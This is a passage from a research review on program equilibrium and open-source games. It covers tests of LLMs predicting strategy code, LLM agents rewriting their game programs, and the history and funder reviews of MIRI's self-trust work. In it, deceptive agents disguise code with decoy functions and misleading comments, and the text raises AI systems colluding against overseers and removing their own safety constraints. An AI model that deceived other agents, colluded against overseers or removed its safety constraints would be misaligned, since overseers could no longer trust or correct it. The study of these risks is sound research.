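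Later work in the field also builds mainly on Tennenholtz. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) cite Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023) when they define games between programs. They cite it again, with the 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, when they recommend such games as a way to design safer multi-agent systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation published that report and supported both Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's work and the work of Cooper and colleagues on programs that simulate each other. Both projects start from program equilibrium, and neither needs Löb's theorem.

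### Reading code without proofs

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, whereas a language model can read the opponent's code and predict what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes language models as "approximate interpreters" and uses them to build a practical form of program equilibrium. The approach depends on how well models can predict a program's behavior, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested.

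They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a Python library. They showed a model one strategy's code and asked whether that strategy would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the strategy to find the right answer. A model might recognize a strategy by its name, so they also prepared two harder versions of the code. The masked version has no comments, and its class names are meaningless. The obfuscated version replaces every name with a random string but keeps the logic.

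The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. "Step by step" means that the model had to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
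| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

Hiding the names made little difference to the best models, so they were probably following the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning helped the weaker models a lot. Without it, Mistral Small did worse than a coin flip.

The scores are hard to interpret. If 70% of the strategies cooperated throughout, for example, a model that always answered "yes" would score 70%. Also, 85 of the 239 strategies act partly at random, so the right answer for them depends on luck. A strategy with a 5% chance of defecting in each round has about a 60% chance of never defecting in 10 rounds, so even a perfect reader would often be wrong about it. The models made more mistakes on the random strategies.

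The opponent in the test also cooperates whatever the strategy does, so the test does not cover circular cases, where Löb's theorem matters. A program that relied on a language model's prediction would lose FairBot's guarantee against exploitation. An error rate of 12% on a fixed set of strategies may understate the risk, since someone can write an opponent's code to mislead the model.

### Agents that rewrite their programs

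Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write the programs. Two agents, both running Kimi K2, each wrote a Python program, and the programs played 10 rounds of a game. Each program could read its opponent's current code while it ran. After the game, each agent saw the other's code and the scores, and wrote a new program. This happened 10 times in a row, and the researchers repeated the experiment 10 times for each pairing.

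All the agents had to maximize their score, but their instructions differed in other ways:

- Selfish agents had no further goal.
- Cooperative agents were to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent, and to defend themselves if necessary.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent, including through the way their code looked.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid that always contains one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for collecting either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

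The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents, though they were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead, according to the language model that classified the code. All three kinds of agent scored best against cooperative agents, which the other two kinds exploited moderately.

In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent worked out that its opponent always headed for the nearest worthwhile coin. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply, and to disguise it with a decoy function and a comment calling the code a slightly improved simple rule. The final program made the predictions but left out the decoy. Such tricks might fool a reader that relies on names and comments, but they would not affect FairBot's search for a proof.

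After the first round, the programs rarely examined the opponent's code while they ran. The agents reacted to it between rounds, and about 90% of their new programs showed some link to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without any access to code, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much reading code contributed.

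Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled a population in which agents that score above average become more common, to see which goals would survive in the long run. In the Coin Game, the selfish agents took over from any starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of only cooperative agents and of only deceptive agents were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture. The researchers describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions for one model, not every program a player could submit.

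A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's main weakness, that it defects against any program whose text differs from its own. The researchers asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents, working without coordination, to write programs that judge how similar the opponent's code is, for example by searching for keywords. In games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat. That strategy could produce similar results even if the programs never compared code.

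### Strategies written in plain English

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used newer models in a different game, where each strategy is a short document in English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units of money and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's strategy implies.

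In the main tournament, each of nine strategies met every strategy, including a copy of itself, in both roles. A player's payoff rises with the logarithm of the money it receives. If two players meet once in each role, their total payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one takes, that player gets 7.55 and the other gets 3.43.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions in this tournament. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 with 78, although Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on eight decisions that Fable 5's safety filters had blocked. A strategy named Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, had the highest total score, 59.1. The strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and the one that always takes scored 40.4.

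Mirror follows FairBot's rule but doesn't require a proof, so two Mirrors could consistently both share or both take. All the models that judged the game decided that they would share. Glass attributes this to the judging model and not to the strategy, so a different judge could decide otherwise, whereas two FairBots cooperate whoever runs them.

The tournament also bears on the dispute about whether PrudentBot should exploit CooperateBot. A strategy named Cooperation Coalition takes from players that always share, on the grounds that they support players that always take. Another, Chivalry, treats each player the way that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from Cooperation Coalition. A player gains 0.68 by taking from an unconditional sharer but loses 3.43 when Chivalry does not share with it, so an exploiter comes out ahead only if there are more than five unconditional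 sharers for every Chivalry player.

Glass also modelled a population in which higher-scoring strategies become more common. When selection was strong, about 80% of 2,000 random starting mixtures ended with Cooperation Coalition well established and the unconditional sharers almost extinct. In the rest, both Chivalry and the unconditional sharers survived. Whether exploiting unconditional sharers is advantageous therefore depends on which other strategies are common.

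### Parameters in place of code

A neural network's behaviour depends on numerical parameters that nobody can read like ordinary code, and the network usually learns by adjusting them in small steps that raise its own score. Such systems may fail to cooperate even if they can see each other's parameters. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention a 2020 study by A. Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other did not reach cooperative equilibria.

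Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, calculate when such learning leads towards cooperation. In their simplest model, each player chooses one number, θ₁ or θ₂, between −B and B. Player 1 then cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and player 2 with probability σ(θ₂ + γθ₁). The number γ, the coupling, determines how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. If γ is 0, the players ignore each other, as in the ordinary game.

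Suppose both parameters are 0, so that each player cooperates half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, we can work out whether player 1 gains by raising θ₁ slightly:

1. Raising its own probability of cooperating by 1 percentage point costs player 1 an average of 0.015.
2. Each percentage point by which player 2 becomes more likely to cooperate earns player 1 an average of 0.035.
3. Because of the coupling, player 2's probability rises by γ percentage points for every point that player 1's rises.
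4. Player 1 therefore gains if 0.035γ is more than 0.015, that is, if γ is more than 3/7, or about 0.43.

For payoffs T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator, the general threshold is

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Below this value, learning that starts near the midpoint moves towards defection, and above it towards cooperation. Todorov and colleagues simulated four standard games and found that the switch from defection to cooperation occurred close to the calculated values.

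The threshold describes only the direction of the first steps, so passing it does not make full cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7 and B is 5. Two players that start together at the midpoint learn to raise their parameters to 5, where they almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. But if player 1 switched to −5, it would cooperate only 18% of the time while player 2 still cooperated 82% of the time, and player 1 would get about 3.94. Player 1 doesn't find this option because it learns by small steps, and each small step away from cooperation lowers its payoff. Todorov and colleagues therefore test for equilibrium separately by comparing a player's payoffs over the whole range of its parameter while the opponent's stays fixed.

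The players also cannot choose the coupling in this model. Each has to respond to the other's parameter, whereas a player in Tennenholtz's setting can submit a program that ignores its opponent. Todorov and colleagues also study a version with a small neural network, in which the probability of cooperating depends on αθ₁ + βθ₂ plus a term that has no effect on the first steps from the midpoint. The ratio β/α takes the place of γ, and the system can learn α and β along with the players' parameters.

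When α started at 1 and β at 1.5, well above the threshold of 3/7, the players reached high joint payoffs. When both started at 0, they often failed to find cooperation, possibly because neither player's behaviour near the midpoint then depends noticeably on any parameter, so changing the parameters barely improves the payoffs. Learning may not find cooperative behaviour even though the network can represent it.

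### When programs see only part of each other

Programs rarely have complete information about each other in practice. An AI system might be able to question another system without seeing its parameters, or might know only which company built the other system. Duclaux and colleagues model this by replacing the opponent's code with a belief, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might be. The belief gives probability 1 to the right program when there is full transparency, and is the same for all opponents when there is none.

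DupocBot can use such a belief by searching, for each program on the list, for a short proof that the program will cooperate. It adds up the probabilities of the programs for which it finds a proof, and cooperates if the total reaches a chosen threshold, called its caution. Suppose it believes there is a 70% chance that its opponent is another DupocBot and a 30% chance that it is DefectBot. It finds a proof only for DupocBot, so the total is 0.7. With a caution of 0.6 it cooperates, and is exploited if the opponent is DefectBot. A program that acts on beliefs can therefore be exploited even if its proof system is sound.

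How much transparency matters depends on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, the player could instead submit a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on receiving that belief. For example, if the opponent sees only how a program responds to a list of test cases, a player could submit a program that cooperates in all the tests and defects in the real game.

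If both players have undetectable deviations, programs make no difference to which outcomes are possible in equilibrium, provided that neither player picks its program at random. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which player 1 takes action a and player 2 takes action b. Let x be player 1's best action against b.
2. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 and takes action x.
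3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still takes action b.
4. Since the original programs form an equilibrium, the switch cannot raise player 1's payoff. So a was already a best action against b.
5. The same argument applies to player 2, so a and b also form an equilibrium of the game without programs.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. With full transparency the argument fails, because no two programs look the same.

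Duclaux and colleagues also simulated cases between these extremes with eight programs, including DupocBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. The payoffs were 3 for a lone defector, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for a lone cooperator. They measured transparency as the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They blurred the beliefs in two ways, making it hard to tell apart either programs that behaved similarly or programs with similar code.

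For each level of caution, full cooperation was possible in equilibrium only once transparency reached a certain threshold. With a caution of 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, all equilibria led to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached full cooperation. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for those based on code. Programs that required certainty before cooperating needed full transparency. These results suggest limiting what AI systems can learn about each other when cooperation between them could mean collusion against the people overseeing them.

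Löb's theorem still matters to these results because it explains why two DupocBots cooperate. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium that Duclaux and colleagues found under full transparency, and both players submit it with a probability of at least 1/9 in each one. The thresholds come from a small set of programs and assume that failed searches have no short proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always allows at least as much cooperation. More transparency can expose a deviation that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it also changes the beliefs that programs act on, which may change what they do.

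## How did these ideas enter alignment research, and how useful have they been there?

Both lines of work grew out of online discussions of decision theory, mostly on LessWrong. From 2009 on, contributors there looked for a theory that would do well in Newcomb's problem, where a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Causal decision theory, the standard theory, recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in them, and players who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside the predictor. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory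 came out of the same discussions.

A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code resembles Newcomb's problem, since each program can act as the other's predictor. Barasz and colleagues make this comparison and say they were inspired by alternatives to causal decision theory, including one by Gary Drescher. By then, Slepnev had written a draft, which he never published, proving that FairBot cooperates with itself.

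Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was meanwhile trying to turn timeless decision theory into a program, later named Masquerade. When Slepnev visited the San Francisco Bay Area in August 2012, he pointed out that Löb's theorem made LaVictoire's design fail, according to MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014). LaVictoire fixed it in September by letting the program move up through different formal systems, and began to write a paper. Slepnev insisted that the paper needed results about optimality. LaVictoire proposed a definition of the best program later that month, but in October he noticed that Masquerade didn't meet it.

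### Two workshops

MIRI was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote about the risks of AI and co-hosted a conference. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Its first research workshop, held from 11 to 18 November 2012, had four participants: Yudkowsky, Christiano from UC Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Barasz from Google.

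Christiano came to the workshop with the idea of a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. By Yudkowsky's account, the four spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help an AI that modifies itself. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found a version that looked as if it might work, which became the reflection principle. Yudkowsky thought that without the hope of a solution they would have produced only more impossibility results. He also warned that the Löbian obstacle remained, because they had neither a computable version of the theory nor a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

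The group posted the draft online in March 2013, and readers soon found a mistake. A missing prime mark limited the main theorem to sentences without the new symbol P, which made it trivial. The proof still established the stronger statement, so Christiano only had to correct the wording.

MIRI (2013) announced eight additional participants for the first nine days of the second workshop, which ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. They were Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Benja Fallenstein from the University of Vienna, Jacob Steinhardt and Jacob Taylor from Stanford, Andrew Critch and Qiaochu Yuan from Berkeley, and LaVictoire, who gave the others a tutorial on Masquerade early in the workshop. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists the three problems that advanced most: Christiano's work on truth, LaVictoire's on cooperation, and Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism. Steinhardt and Dewey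 later became two of the most careful critics of this research.

### Publication, money and outside logicians

Most of the early results circulated as drafts on MIRI's website. The cooperation paper appeared as a preprint in January 2014, and a shortened version went to a workshop at AAAI-14, a large AI conference, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2014). Critch was a MIRI research fellow when he wrote his bounded version of Löb's theorem, which later became a journal article. Fallenstein and Kumar presented their HOL4 work on self-trust at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving.

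Private donors paid for most of this work. MIRI's income in 2015 was about $1.6 million, and only about $167,000 of it came from grants. Grants became a larger source of money in 2016, when the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, its largest grant up to then. Blake Borgeson had also recently donated $300,000 (MIRI 2016).

The work on probability and truth attracted the most interest from logicians and philosophers outside MIRI. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* records a talk that Christiano gave in Harvard's logic series in October 2013. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Gregory Wheeler, both at LMU Munich, attended a workshop in Oxford that November, according to MIRI's *Research Workshops*. Ramana Kumar also attended, two years before he and Fallenstein published their work on HOL4. Campbell-Moore published her theory of undetermined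 probabilities in 2015.

MIRI's December 2013 workshop brought in the mathematical physicist John Baez, the logicians Nate Ackerman and Cameron Freer, and the mathematician Will Sawin. Participants wrote up seven short results within days, because earlier workshops had been slow to publish theirs. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* recommends a blog post by Baez as an introduction. So the mathematics interested specialists with no particular stake in AI safety, which suggests it is good mathematics but doesn't show that the obstacle matters for AI.

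### Would careful reasoning be enough?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff valued the Löbian obstacle as a case where a sensible-looking design fails for an exact reason, from which researchers might learn what the design lacks. They never claimed that Gödel's or Löb's theorem would prevent anyone from building a powerful AI. In a 2013 online exchange, Steinhardt doubted that there was much to learn from the obstacle, and Fallenstein defended the research.

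No algorithm can decide an interesting property of behaviour for every possible program, but engineers verify complex software by choosing programs that are easy to check. Steinhardt, who had worked on software verification, argued that a self-modifying AI could do the same. For example, it could divide the states of the world into finitely many groups and list the moves between groups that a new decision rule might cause, listing too many rather than too few. Checking a property of the resulting finite diagram is routine. More generally, the AI could require a proof of safety with every change.

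Fallenstein replied that this last proposal was where MIRI's work had started, and that undecidability was not the problem. To conclude that such an AI is safe, Steinhardt has to reason that a change with a safety proof really is safe. The AI needs the same step when it considers its successors, but Löb's theorem prevents it from taking that step. The designers of the first system cannot examine the design of its millionth descendant, so their confidence has to come from a general argument that each system builds only safe successors. Fallenstein thought that finite diagrams suit a program whose behaviour we can describe in advance, but not one that writes another program, which then learns about the world.

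Steinhardt's main objection was that people reason about themselves and each other without running into Löb's theorem, so he wanted a concrete example of a realistic system that would. Fallenstein couldn't give one, because nobody at the time could write down a general AI, and offered toy models instead. Steinhardt also complained that the group did not test its ideas against existing work. Fallenstein conceded one case, in which participants at the July 2013 workshop lost time because they didn't know Haim Gaifman's work on logical uncertainty well enough.

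Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Suppose that a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become far more intelligent by making a billion small changes to itself, judging each one as carefully as a person can. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with different values or to stop long before the billionth change for lack of confidence. Even if each change independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the emulation's values, the chance that at least one of them did so would be about 63%. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the confidence required. Steinhardt thought that some other kind of reasoning, closer to the human kind, would probably be safe enough.

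Neither view has had a real test, because today's self-modifying systems accept changes based on test scores, which give much less assurance than either Steinhardt or Fallenstein had in mind. But Steinhardt was right that proof is not the only way to limit errors over a long series of changes, since the Statistical Gödel Machine does it with an error budget. Its tests might still miss the kind of damage that worried Fallenstein.

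### The funder's reviews

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI came with a frank assessment of its research. MIRI submitted five recent results it considered noteworthy. Four technical advisors (Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed the work. Dewey, by then at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda.

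Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other research it might fund, though it called the second judgement "particularly tentative". The reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive, and Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave a smaller one, partly because so few people had worked on these risks for long and partly because it thought its assessment might be wrong. MIRI had predicted that, without much more discussion, reviewers would probably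 be unimpressed even if the work was good.

This review is limited evidence about the research in the previous sections. Four of the five results concerned probabilities for logical statements. Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL4 was the only one about self-trust in the strict sense, and it was the clear exception to the reviewers' verdict. The external reviewer of that work suggested that few computer scientists could have done it. The sample did not include the cooperation results, because Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid conflicts of interest over papers that Christiano had co-written.

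A year later the funder gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction, the market algorithm whose prices satisfy a self-trust theorem. Most of the advisors' arguments still left the funder sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable.

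Dewey set out his own view in 2017. He considered the part of MIRI's agenda called highly reliable agent design, which seeks complete and principled theories of how an AI system should reason and decide, and includes the work on trusting successors. He accepted much of the motivation. If designers don't understand what an advanced system is doing, they will make mistakes, and some mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 10% chance that this research, once mature, would significantly help people to build aligned AI. He had three main reasons:

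- He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone to design or repair an actual AI system. He thought that finding some would be the likeliest way for his estimate to rise.
- The research had few strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who took the risks seriously.
- Training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve seemed more promising, and would leave little for the theory to add.

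Dewey still supported some of this work, because others were likely to neglect it and a 10% chance that it would be very useful was worth something. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this work as one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that he did not expect an AI system to need a proof of safety or bug-free code before it was worth running. He was concerned about small early decisions that make a system very hard to align later. He compared them to the early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security flaws. He also cited the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as basic theory that engineers came to rely on. When Dewey asked which specific failures the research would prevent,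 MIRI's side answered that open problems and failures rarely match one to one, and that better understanding should help with many failures at once.

That is a reasonable description of basic science, but it makes the claim hard to check. If no particular failure depends on a particular theorem, the research can go a long time without applications and its supporters need not change their minds. Dewey asked for one example of an axiomatic theory that had improved a real system, which was a fair test. MIRI replied with analogies from other fields and pointed to the usefulness of Bayesian ideas in machine learning.

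### Who still works on self-trust?

MIRI began to broaden its research before these reviews appeared. In May 2016 it announced a second agenda, on safe systems descended from existing machine learning, and that August it held the first of four workshops on the subject. The ninth and last workshop listed in the original series on logic, probability and reflection took place in November 2016.

By late 2024, Abram Demski knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so. He was recruiting collaborators for an unfunded project and asking readers for small donations. He nevertheless thought tiling was perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety. He argued that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it, even if they never intend to give it the chance. He also hoped that a realistic theory of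 when one mind can trust another would tell people when to trust an AI, but admitted that the results were far from offering any advice that wasn't already obvious. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with two co-authors, followed in 2025.

One commenter asked Demski whether the Löbian obstacle was worth the extra difficulty. The commenter preferred to assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest of the system becomes very powerful, which might make it easier to show that the system ends up with desirable properties. Demski answered that he had lost interest in the Löbian version of tiling because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. But he did not accept the commenter's alternative. If we don't understand the algorithm that training produces, it might contain an inner agent with its own views about self-improvement,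 so keeping the outer algorithm fixed would not determine what the system does.

Current work on self-improving AI mostly cites the Löbian obstacle as background. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* lists it as one of two formal obstacles to recursive self-improvement, credits probabilistic reflection with a partial way around it, and says "we eschew exact self-verification". *The Self-Improvement Problem* cites the tiling and Vingean reflection papers as related work but bases its theorem on different constructions. The survey by Pu and colleagues cites the 2013 draft, but it organizes the field around evidence that improvements are genuine, that safety constraints survive each update and that people can still intervene. The self-improving systems in this work are built around large language models, which is close to the case where Open Philanthropy's advisors expected MIRI's research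 to help least.

### Why cooperation found more takers

Researchers have continued to build on the cooperation results. Critch did further work with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, Caspar Oesterheld related FairBot to programs that simulate each other, and Duclaux and colleagues answered several of Critch's open questions in 2026. Nobody seems to have studied why the work on cooperation and the work on self-trust fared so differently.

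The cooperation paper added to an existing line of research. Game theorists had written about programs that read each other since the 1980s, and Tennenholtz's 2004 paper had already led to work on coalitions and on players with incomplete information. A critic in the 2013 debate complained that modal agents belonged to a decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else studied. That proved too pessimistic, although much of the later research uses Tennenholtz's framework without Löb's theorem. Researchers on self-trust could draw on a large literature on provability, but no comparable group was already asking how a program could trust its successor.

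Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, so anyone who wants to explain their cooperation has a reason to learn it. The theorem is also an objection to one design for self-improving agents, but most researchers have avoided the problem by choosing a different design. Demski now thinks Löb-like reasoning may be important mainly for coordination between agents, and even there he hopes to replace the theorem with Payor's lemma.

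Critch and his co-authors also posed ten well-defined open problems, several of which are only to determine the outcome of a particular match. A newcomer can work on these without first deciding what a good agent is. Demski also offers mathematical subproblems, but he says that new tiling theorems need new ideas, and that finding those ideas takes philosophical skill.

Poor communication is a less convincing explanation. Much the same people produced the work on self-trust and the work on cooperation, at the same workshops, so their writing habits can't explain why one spread further than the other. Dewey did accept that MIRI's position outside universities and its unusual writing style had put off some AI researchers, and he blamed something similar for philosophers' cool reception of its decision theory.
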